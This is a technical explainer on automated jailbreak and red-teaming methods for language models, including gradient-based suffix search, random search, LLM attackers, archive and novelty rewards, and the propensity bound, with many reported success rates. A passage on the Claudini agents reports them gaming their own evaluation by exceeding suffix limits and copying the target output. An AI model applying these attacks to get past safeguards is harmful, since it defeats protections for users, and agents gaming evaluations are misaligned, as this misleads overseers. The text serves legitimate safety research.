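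The method depends on a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length is ideal, because a 2,000-token response is closer to 6,000 tokens than a 500-token one is. Refusals have no intermediate scores when the judge returns only 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score for a partial response would be its probability of ending in failure, but calculating that means solving the original problem. Eshra and colleagues tested only length and repetition, so it is still unclear whether their approach can estimate how often a model gives harmful help.

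Their prompts are also artificial. The program draws 200 random numbers and uses a small language model's token vectors to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. When the researchers used token vectors from a different small model, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 55% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Each estimate is valid for its own set of prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present their results as controlled comparisons between models, not as forecasts of what users will see.

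### When the prompts change

A more realistic population of prompts would help, and deployment simulation, which replays conversations like those of real users, provides one at the cost of missing very rare failures. But any estimate over prompts still applies only to its own reference distribution. The overall failure rate is the sum of D(x) × p(x), each prompt's share times its elicitation probability. If the traffic changes to D′(x) and no prompt becomes more than R times as common, then

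Σ D′(x) × p(x) ≤ R × Σ D(x) × p(x)

so the failure rate rises by at most a factor of R. For a gradual change in what people ask, R might be modest, and an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would still be reassuring.

An attacker can make R as large as they like. If one prompt in a billion always breaks the model and all others are safe, the failure rate is 10⁻⁹. But for an attacker who finds that prompt and sends it every time, the failure rate is 100%. Jones and colleagues exclude such adaptive attackers from their forecasts. The estimates could also help an attacker. Angell and colleagues note that knowing which rewording raises the risk most could guide a search for jailbreaks.

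An estimate of p(x) for a fixed prompt x stays valid when traffic changes, because p(x) doesn't depend on how many people send x. But it holds only for the same model, system prompt and sampling settings, and an attacker can switch to another prompt. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and updating the forecast as they grow. That could catch a gradual drift in what users ask, but someone who arrives with a working jailbreak will succeed before the forecast is updated.

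## Searching for adversarial text token by token

An attacker can use a program that adds a short suffix to the request and keeps changing the suffix until the target model complies. The program needs a measure of whether each change helped. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 is little use for this, because nearly every early attempt scores 0.

### The suffix objective

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, score a suffix by how likely it makes a chosen opening to the response. If x is the request, s the suffix and y₁ to y_H the tokens of the opening, the loss is

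L(s) = −log P(y₁, y₂, …, y_H | x, s)

and the program looks for the s that makes it smallest. A loss of 6 means that the opening has a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. The opening agrees to help and restates the request, and the target model writes the rest. Because safety training mostly changes how a response begins, a model that has started this way usually goes on to answer.

This opening is a compromise between targeting a complete harmful answer and targeting only the first word. A complete answer is just one of many possible answers, and targeting it would tie the suffix to a single request. The first word alone is too little, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" a likely first word.

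### Greedy coordinate gradient

Gradient descent repeatedly changes every input slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It doesn't work directly on text because a token can only be replaced with another token. A program can adjust the numbers that represent a token, but the result usually matches no token, and rounding to the nearest one can raise the loss again.

Trying every possible single-token swap would avoid the problem but require far too much computation. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the program would have to run the model on 640,000 swaps to take one step.

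GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. It represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. The gradient then has one entry g for every token in the vocabulary, and replacing the current token c with a token v should change the loss by roughly g_v − g_c. This straight-line estimate is unreliable for a change as large as a whole token, so the program checks a sample of the swaps exactly:

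1. Compute the loss for the current suffix, and its gradient at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. Twenty positions give 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Choose 512 of these swaps at random and run the model to find the actual loss for each.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

After the usual 500 rounds, the program has tested 256,000 suffixes. In each round it adopts the best of the 512 swaps, even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise.

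Suppose a tester wants a model to answer a question about boiling an egg with a reply that begins "Ahoy, here is how to boil an egg". The suffix has three tokens and its loss is 6.0. In one round with only three candidates, the invented numbers might be:

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token becomes "harbour" | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
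| Second token becomes "captain" | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Third token becomes "seven" | 3.2 | 6.8 | 0.1% |

The gradient favours "seven", but that token makes the opening less likely, so the program chooses "captain" instead. It then computes new gradients because the best token for one position depends on the tokens in the others. Real suffixes are usually less coherent than this example.

### The original results

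An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked nearly the same way but picked one position in advance each round and tried swaps only there. Sampling swaps across all positions, as GCG does, made a large difference. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat produce exact harmful sentences, GCG succeeded on 57% of them and AutoPrompt on 3%. On the less protected Vicuna 7B, the rates were 88% and 25%.

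They also built universal suffixes, meant to work on any request. The program starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far, summing the losses and gradients over them. One suffix trained on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

These early figures probably overstate how often the answers were harmful, because the scoring checked for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which used the same method, lists about 30 of them, including the word "illegal".

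### Searching without gradients

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes a simpler program that needs no gradients. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a chosen word such as "Sure". It repeats this up to 10,000 times. The suffix comes after a handwritten template of rules that also push the model towards compliance.

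The researchers tested 50 requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the response 10 out of 10. They got the best results by starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With random search from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
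| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With a good starting suffix, most requests took fewer than 200 rounds. Running 4,000 rounds on Llama 3 8B took 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

A low success rate for GCG is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 77% of requests with a Mistral model but only 5% with Llama 3 8B, and attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already jailbroken Llama 3 8B on every request they tried. They used different requests and a different judge, but they also used a template, which GCG did not have.

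Success also depends on the length of the suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 25 tokens worked best on Gemma 7B with 1,000 rounds of search, and that shorter and longer suffixes succeeded less often. The search had more trouble finding good long suffixes, even though a longer suffix offers more choices and so should do at least as well. With 60 tokens, the model also tended to answer an unrelated request.

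Random search still needs the probabilities of the model's first tokens. OpenAI's service revealed these for the 20 most likely tokens, and random search used them to raise the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 28% with the template alone to 96%. The reported probabilities varied when the researchers repeated the same query, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so some apparent improvements were noise. A service can block this search by hiding the probabilities, and it could also look for users who send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

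It is unclear how much the gradients contribute. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to make an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B follow commands hidden in its data. They then replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the original. The benchmark checked whether the agent had carried out the command, so the result isn't due to a lenient judge. On this task, testing many candidates exactly seems to matter more than using gradients to choose them, but this result comes from only one small model.

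### Training a model to write suffixes

GCG's suffixes are easy to notice. A filter can measure how predictable a text of n tokens is by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(sᵢ | earlier tokens))

Ordinary prose has low perplexity. If a model considered all 32,000 tokens equally likely at every position, any text would have a perplexity of 32,000. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, measured about 91,000 for GCG's universal suffixes against Vicuna 7B, so a typical token in them was even less predictable than it would be if all tokens were equally likely.

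Paulus and colleagues instead trained a language model to write readable suffixes. Their loss has an extra term for unnatural text:

L(s) = −Σ (1/t) × log P(yₜ | x, s, earlier tokens of y) − λ × log P(s | x)

The factor 1/t gives the first tokens of the opening the most weight, and λ sets how much readability counts. Training alternates between two steps. First, the attacker model proposes 48 candidates for each next token, and the program uses the loss to decide which partial suffixes to extend. Then the attacker model trains on the best suffixes found so far, which improves its next proposals. The method needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients.

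Training the attacker model took about 16 hours for a 7-billion-parameter target. It could then write a new suffix in one or two seconds, while the older methods took at least 20 minutes. The training therefore saves time overall for anyone who needs more than about 50 suffixes.

At least one of ten suffixes worked on 87.5% of new requests to Vicuna 7B, with an average perplexity of 12, compared with 83% for GCG's universal suffixes. On Llama 2 7B the success rate was only 8%, or 46% when the attacker model was first trained on suffixes built against a Vicuna model. GCG's universal suffixes reached 2% on Llama 2 7B, far below the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported, so results for nominally the same attack depend heavily on the set-up.

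Readable suffixes may also be weaker against other models. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a similar generator on gibberish suffixes. With 200 tries per request, it jailbroke GPT-4o on 18% of 50 requests, compared with 4% for AdvPrompter.

### When a suffix works on another model

An attacker who can't see a model's probabilities can search on an open model and hope the result also works on the closed one. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on two related open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on 388 new requests to commercial chatbots. One suffix worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 29% with GPT-4 and 2% with Claude 2. With four suffixes to try on each request, the rates were 87%, 47% and 2%. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why OpenAI's models were much easier to break. Transfer to the commercial models improved during the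 first half of the 500 search rounds and then declined, apparently because the suffix was fitting quirks of the open models.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment on 13 open models with a stricter judge. Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco did not increase harmful answers at all on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B, three models that developers had trained on preferences between answers. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Models that had learned safety only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack, although many of them refused plain harmful requests.

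Transfer also has a direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. They measured how far a suffix s pushes a request x away from the refusal direction r inside the model:

push = a(x) · r − a(x, s) · r

where a is the model's activation just after the user's text. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that produced little of the refusal direction to begin with were easier to break. A suffix that has to overcome a strongly trained refusal may simply push harder than a weaker model requires.

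Testing whether a suffix transfers to another model requires measuring what it adds to the rest of the prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried their template on Claude models, with and without a suffix found on GPT-4. With one attempt per request, the suffix raised the success rate on Claude 3 Sonnet from 2% to 70%. On Claude 2.0, the template alone succeeded 92% of the time and the suffix added nothing. On Claude 3 Opus, the combination never worked, even with 100 attempts per request.

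Newer results are less favourable to attackers without access to a model's weights. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, where injections designed to work across tasks succeeded 8% of the time.

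### Agents that improve the search

Researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now develop better ones. The agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote search programs rather than attack text. They were given the code and results of more than 30 existing methods. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new program, tested it under a fixed computing budget and used the outcome to plan the next one.

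One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their programs on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested the programs on 40 others. The best existing method got the model to classify 48% of the harmful requests as safe, while programs from two independent runs reached 75% and 80%. The existing methods had a lower loss than the agents' programs on the development request but a higher one on the new requests, so they had overfitted.

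In the second experiment, the agents practised on three small models, trying to make each one output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search could help. The researchers then used the resulting programs to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The best programs succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best older method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. However, the programs only had to make the model output the word "Hacked", which is much easier than getting an agent to carry out a harmful task.

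Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full library. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to free a stuck search, such as replacing a few tokens at random. The researchers suspect that their set-up discouraged more original work, because an agent had to run a whole attack to test any idea.

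The agents also cheated. After about 95 attempts in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. Testing on held-out cases exposed this, because its score had improved only on the development request. An agent running on GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the desired output into the starting suffix, and the researchers excluded this kind of cheating from their main comparison.

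*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed this way. That seems reasonable for open models, where an attacker can run the same loop. The attacks need gradients, so they can't be run directly on a closed model.

### Low loss without a harmful answer

All these programs optimize for a particular opening to the model's reply, but the attacker wants the answer that follows. Kumar and colleagues note that a low loss, which means the model is likely to produce that opening, is neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak. Many suffixes that GCG discards for their higher loss would have worked, and keeping them provides far more examples for training a model to generate suffixes.

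Judges also make the opposite error of counting a harmless answer as a jailbreak, which is more misleading because it looks like success. One of AdvPrompter's suffixes turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a request for help recognising it. The model agreed and gave harmless advice, which the phrase-matching judge counted as a jailbreak. When Paulus and colleagues used Souly and colleagues' stricter judge, success rates fell by 10% to 15%. A language model used as a judge can make the same mistake. Claude 2.1 sometimes agreed to a request and then returned the template's five numbered steps with nothing filled in, and GPT-4 gave those responses 10 out of 10.

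Such errors also affect any attacker model that learns from the results. Kumar and colleagues used a stricter judge to remove about 1.6 million supposed successes from their training data. The generator trained on the smaller set broke Llama 2 7B on 99% of requests within 100 tries, up from 96%.

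## Using language models to find failures

A program that swaps tokens learns only whether a number went up or down. A language model can read a refusal, guess what caused it and rewrite the whole request in ordinary language. Researchers therefore use one language model to attack another, in a loop with four steps:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt meant to produce some unwanted behaviour.
2. The target model responds.
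3. A judge scores the response.
4. The score, and sometimes the response too, guides the attacker's next prompt.

The attacker can use this feedback without any training if the program adds the response and score to the attacker's prompt. Alternatively, the tester can use the score as a reward to train the attacker with reinforcement learning. That takes thousands of attempts, but the attacker can then apply what it has learned to new requests. In most versions, the tester needs only black-box access to the target.

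In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to find failures in another. In their simplest method, the attacking model wrote many test questions, and the researchers kept those that led to replies a classifier marked as harmful. They also trained the attacking model on the results, including by reinforcement learning.

PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, refines a single prompt. The attacker model receives its earlier prompts with the target's responses and the judge's scores, then writes a revised prompt, usually for no more than about twenty queries. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) adds branching. The attacker writes several revisions at each step, and another model discards any that have strayed from the original request. The target responds to the rest, and only the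 highest-scoring prompts are kept for the next step. Branching uses more queries per round but makes the search less likely to get stuck on one bad idea.

Both methods start from a harmful request that a person has supplied, so they find new ways to ask for known harms.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker writes prompt x with probability π(x), and the prompt works with probability R(x). If success is the only reward, training tries to maximise

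Σ π(x) × R(x)

An attacker reaches the maximum by putting all the probability on the single best prompt. If one prompt works 90% of the time and a thousand others work 89% of the time, the ideal attacker writes only the first. A developer who patched that prompt would learn nothing about the others.

Adding an entropy bonus, β × H(π), to the attacker's reward encourages varied prompts, but the attacker also needs something to keep its prompts close to natural text, such as a penalty for moving too far from its original weights. Here H is the entropy, −Σ π(x) log π(x). With the bonus alone, the best attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to exp(R(x)/β). If β is 0.1, the 90% prompt is only about 1.1 times as likely as each of the others, and a prompt that never works is about 1/8,100 as likely as the best one. But useless strings outnumber useful ones so heavily that the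 attacker would still write almost only useless strings.

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with and without the penalty on one unwanted behaviour. Without it, two of three attackers ended up with almost no variety in their prompts. Their success scores were about as good as those of attackers trained with a moderate penalty, so a tester who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the lack of variety.

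### An archive of attacks

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) made variety part of the search itself. They used a grid with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. One round of the search goes as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the grid. It also picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
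2. A language model rewrites the prompt for the new cell's risk category and then for its style. A role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelled prompt about fraud.
3. If the result is too similar to the prompt it came from, the program discards it.
4. The target responds to the new prompt, and a judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The judge votes several times, with the order of the responses swapped to cancel out any preference for position.
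5. The prompt with the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

A prompt competes only with others in its own cell, so an excellent role-play prompt can't replace a mediocre misspelled one. Comparing responses in pairs also lets the search keep replacing prompts with better ones, whereas on a fixed scale a prompt that reached the top score could never be replaced.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of search against each of several open models. GPT-4, which was not used in the search, judged about 92% of the final prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. On a sample of 100 responses, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

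These rates are for the prompts kept after an average of 20 tries per cell. The program could also choose any request within a risk category, including an easy one. The rates are therefore not comparable with success rates on a fixed list of requests.

The search did better when it could rewrite prompts from one cell for use in another than when it wrote every new prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Apparently an idea that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

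The grid guarantees only the variety its designers thought of, so it has no cell for an attack style they didn't list. Prompts in two different cells may also exploit the same weakness.

### Rewards for novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without fixed categories. The attacker earns a bonus for prompts that differ from those it has already written. In simplified form,

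reward = success − λ × average similarity to earlier prompts

One measure of similarity counts shared runs of words, and another compares the prompts' meanings using vectors from a separate language model. If the similarity penalty has a weight λ of 0.5, a prompt that works 90% of the time but has a similarity of 0.9 to earlier prompts gets a reward of 0.45. A prompt that works 70% of the time with a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.60. The reward for an idea falls as the attacker keeps repeating it, which encourages exploration.

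The attacker can still earn this bonus by reusing the same trick on a new topic. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) dealt with topics and methods separately. A language model first writes a varied list of goals, each with its own rules for judging success. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at one goal and gets a larger reward for attempts that differ from the previous ones. Since the goal stays the same, the attacker has to change its method.

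If the weight λ on the novelty bonus is too small, the attacker repeats itself, and if it is too large, the attacker produces unusual prompts that don't work.

### Working backwards from a response

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, turned the problem round. They gave the attacker a piece of text y and asked for a prompt x that would make the target produce it. The attacker trains to maximise

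E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ × H(x | y) − β₂ × E[−log P(x)]

where P is the target's probability. The first term rewards prompts that make the text likely. The second rewards variety among prompts for the same text, and the third penalises gibberish, because −log P(x) is large when the target finds the prompt itself improbable. With β₁ and β₂ both set to 1, the best possible attacker follows Bayes' rule and writes x with probability proportional to P(x) × P(y | x). In other words, it writes each prompt as often as that prompt would have come before y in text from the target.

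Training has three stages. In the first, the researchers collect ordinary prompts, record the target's responses and train the attacker to predict the prompt from the response. Getting the target's response to a prompt is easy, so they can produce as much training data as they like. They used a million prompt-response pairs in their experiment on web text.

This teaches the attacker to write prompts on the right subject, but they may not work. In the second stage, the attacker writes several prompts for each desired response, and the program computes how likely each prompt is to make the target give that response. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, then teaches the attacker to favour the prompts that work better.

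At this point the attacker often discovers that it can simply tell the target to repeat the text. That works, but says little about the target. The third stage therefore trains a new attacker with a different reward:

log P(y | x) − λ × log p_old(x | y)

Here p_old is the probability that the earlier attackers would write this prompt, and suppose λ is 0.5. A request to repeat the text succeeds with probability 0.8, and the earlier attackers write it with probability 0.01, so its reward is about 2.1. A less obvious prompt succeeds with probability only 0.3, but the earlier attackers write it with probability one in a million, so its reward is about 5.7. The new attacker therefore learns to write the less obvious prompt. The researchers repeat this process several times and pool the attackers.

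On web text, preference training raised the average log-probability of the desired text from −1.23 to −0.92, but reduced the measure of variety from 0.90 to 0.40. Pooling four rounds of attackers raised variety to 1.43. The pooled attackers' prompts averaged −1.15, worse than the −0.92 from preference training alone, but the best of several prompts reached −0.53, better than the −0.62 from preference training alone. Variety therefore improves the result as well as the coverage when a tester can try several prompts and keep the best.

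Li and colleagues then used the method to jailbreak Llama 3.1 8B on 50 harmful requests, choosing the best of 25 prompts for each request. The attacker succeeded on 42% of requests after the first stage and 98% after preference training. The pooled attackers also reached 98%, and their variety score was about seven times as high. The judge sometimes counted harmless responses as successes, so these rates are probably somewhat too high.

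Attacks built on this model worked on 98% of the requests with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The limited success on GPT-4o and Claude may come partly from jailbreaks written by people, since the first-stage data consisted of real conversations with chatbots, which can include them. When the researchers used synthetic conversations instead, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama 3.1 8B but fell to at most 8% on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude.

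The method can also search for a behaviour described in words. One attacker writes a response that fits the description, and another then looks for a prompt that would produce it. Li and colleagues used this method to get Llama 3.1 8B to support common misconceptions, and succeeded on 85% of 3,600 cases within 25 tries. An attacker trained to write the prompt directly from the description did much worse.

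### When the target refuses everything

The intermediate response may help because the target's probability of producing a particular text changes at least slightly with every prompt, which lets the attacker improve gradually. By contrast, a judge that scores sampled responses may receive only refusals and give every prompt the same score.

The attacker then has nothing to learn from. A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization, compares the prompts in a batch:

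advantage = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the target refuses every prompt, every score equals the average and all the advantages are zero, so training treats a prompt that nearly worked the same as a hopeless one.

If each prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of success and the attacker writes 64 per batch, only about one batch in 160 will contain a success. A run of 400 batches, the length Burzyński and colleagues used, would contain two or three successes among 25,600 attempts, which gives the attacker very little to learn from.

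Sometimes the attacker model refuses to write attacks. Burzyński and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been through safety training and often declined. Brief training on compliant answers cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 92% to 2%. The model would then write attacks, but the training didn't help it tell promising prompts from bad ones.

### The propensity bound

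The research lab Transluce proposed a smoother reward in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, Schwettmann explains that the key is to sample responses from a separate model that shows the unwanted behaviour more readily than the target does.

For a fixed prompt x, let p(y) and q(y) again be the probabilities that the target and the more compliant model give response y. Let S(y) be a positive score that is higher the more clearly the response shows the behaviour. The attacker should raise the target's average score,

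E_p[S] = Σ p(y) × S(y)

As in importance sampling, this equals a weighted average over the other model's responses:

E_p[S] = E_q[S × p / q]

The next step takes logarithms. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, for instance, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives only 10. Therefore

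log E_p[S] ≥ E_q[log S + log p − log q]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. To estimate it, the tester samples a response from the compliant model, has the judge score it, and computes how likely each model was to produce it. The attacker receives this estimate as its reward.

Suppose the compliant model is equally likely to give a particular harmful response to two prompts, while the target would give it with probability 10⁻⁹ after the first and 10⁻⁶ after the second. Sampling from the target would almost certainly produce refusals to both prompts, so they would earn the same reward. The bound gives the second prompt an extra reward of log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the attacker can improve long before the target gives a harmful response in sampling.

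Taking logarithms also reduces the effect of the enormous weights that can make an importance-sampling estimate erratic, but the resulting bound may be far below the target's true chance of failing. Suppose the compliant model splits its responses equally between two harmful answers, each with a score of 1. If the target gives one with probability 10⁻⁴ and the other with probability 10⁻⁸, its true chance of failing is about one in 10,000, but the bound is only one in 500,000.

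The gap between the bound and the true risk can mislead the attacker. If the attacker rewrites the prompt so that the second answer's probability rises to 10⁻⁶, the bound becomes ten times as high while the true risk rises by only 1%. The gap closes when q(y) is proportional to p(y) × S(y), but as with importance sampling, nobody can build that ideal model in practice.

A prompt with a high bound, estimated from enough samples, is therefore dangerous, but a prompt with a low bound may be dangerous too. The tester also needs to know the probability that the target will give a particular response, which most commercial services don't reveal.

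Transluce used the bound to train attackers against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the attackers found previously unknown failures, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The prompts were in natural language and looked realistic, but Schwettmann points out that the method doesn't show how often such situations arise in real use. Partly for that reason, *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for whole categories of everyday queries instead of single prompts.

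### Starting with an easier target

An attacker could also train against a weaker target, but Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) note in *AgenticRed* that attackers trained this way tend to overfit and then do poorly against stronger models.

In October 2026, Burzyński and colleagues tried moving from weak to strong in small steps. They first trained an adjustment to the target's weights that almost eliminated its refusals. If W is the original set of weights and ΔW the adjustment, the attacker practises on

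W + α × ΔW

with α starting at 1. Each time the average score for a batch reaches 60 out of 100, α falls by 0.2, until the attacker faces the original model. The steps have to be small enough. In one test with only two steps, all three attackers coped with the half-strength adjustment and then failed against the original.

The researchers compared this curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training on the original target. For attackers trained on a single behaviour, they chose behaviours that thousands of earlier prompts had failed to produce. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target, though its rates ranged from under 1% to 61%. The bound had almost no success in 11 of them.

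The result was different when one attacker trained on eight behaviours together. The researchers then tested it on 39 others, with one attempt per prompt:

| Training method | Held-out success on Gemma 4 31B | Held-out success on GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7% | 56% |
| Curriculum | 44% | 54% |
| Propensity bound | 60% | 63% |

Direct training did surprisingly well on GPT-OSS-120B. A mixture of easy and hard behaviours may form a natural curriculum, because the attacker has some early successes on the easy ones to build on.

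It is less clear why the bound failed on single behaviours. In many runs the attacker was still refusing to write attacks at the end of training. When the researchers removed those refusals in one setting, only one of three runs succeeded, and larger batches didn't help. The bound was also sensitive to the weight given to the judge's score. In a tuning test, a weight of 1.1 gave a 20% success rate, while 0.9 gave zero and 1.3 gave less than 1%. Each setting was run only once, so some of this variation may be chance, but the method evidently needs careful tuning. The researchers also used a different compliant model and smaller batches than Transluce had, so the single-behaviour results don't settle how well the bound works in general.

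### Attackers for new goals

An attacking model is of limited use to a developer if it has to be retrained for every kind of failure. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to pursue any attack goal that a tester describes in words. They were particularly interested in failures that ordinary filters for offensive or criminal material miss, such as a coding assistant recommending a software package that doesn't exist.

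For each goal, a larger model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a set of instructions for the judge. This material produced 36,220 training tasks. The attacker earns a low reward for output that contains no usable prompt, slightly more for a usable prompt that fails and a high reward for one that succeeds. The middle reward helps the attacker learn the right format early on, but it is the same for every usable prompt that fails.

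Padmakumar and colleagues tested the attacker on 29,400 tasks with goals it had not seen. They measured success with purpose-built detectors that were not used in training, so the attacker could not have learned to exploit them. The attacker still did better than the same model without this training. OpenAI has trained an attacker called GPT-Red on a much larger scale, and uses its attacks to strengthen the company's own models.

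Other researchers improve the program around the attacker model without changing the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5 write complete attack systems as code, test several on a small set of requests and keep the best one in each generation as an example for the next. The resulting systems succeeded on 98% of requests with Llama 3 8B and 100% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 75% and 47% for PAIR. They also reached 100% on GPT-5.1.

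The results are more modest on a stricter measure, Souly and colleagues' scale, where 1 means a fully useful harmful answer. The evolved system for Llama 3 8B averaged 0.59 and PAIR averaged 0.12. The evolved system is clearly stronger on both measures, but many of its successes must have been partial. Its programs could run the judge during an attack and stop as soon as the judge classified a response as a success. That judge wrongly flagged a quarter of the responses that most human raters considered safe.

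Attackers can also use tools built for legitimate work. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three programs that developers use to improve prompts and had them maximise a danger score instead. The average score for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.1 supplied the score that guided the search, so part of the increase may reflect prompts fitted to GPT-5.1's scoring.

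Any search that optimises strongly for a judge's score will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target model's. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports that its first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation, and that automated searches often exploit such mistakes, especially when the real behaviour is hard to produce. The researchers had people label the responses the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its decisions consistently matched the labels.

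Using a second judge helps to detect the problem, but doesn't settle which judge is right. When Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore a sample of their results, different judges agreed on success or failure 78% to 90% of the time. Their main judge, run twice on the same responses, gave the same verdict 93% of the time. The judges differed over technical correctness, which the researchers think only human experts could settle.

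## Finding failures that ordinary users would meet

Hardly anyone types an adversarial suffix by accident, but any user might ask an ordinary question that the model answers badly, and would have little reason to distrust the answer.

Suppose a service answers 100 million messages a day, and one in 100,000 is about a subject on which the model gives bad advice 30% of the time. Then about 300 people a day get bad advice.

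Fixed test sets can easily miss such questions. A set of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic has a 1% chance of including a message on that subject. Developers also write test prompts by hand or reuse ones that broke earlier models, so their sets mostly cover known failures. Automated attackers search more widely, but few users will ever send the exact prompts they find, even the natural-sounding ones found with the help of the propensity bound.

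### Searching for kinds of question

Rahn and colleagues instead search for categories of query, a method they call abstractive red-teaming. A category is defined by one or more attributes, such as being in Chinese and asking about family roles. If a model often fails across a category, a user can trigger the failure without using any particular wording.

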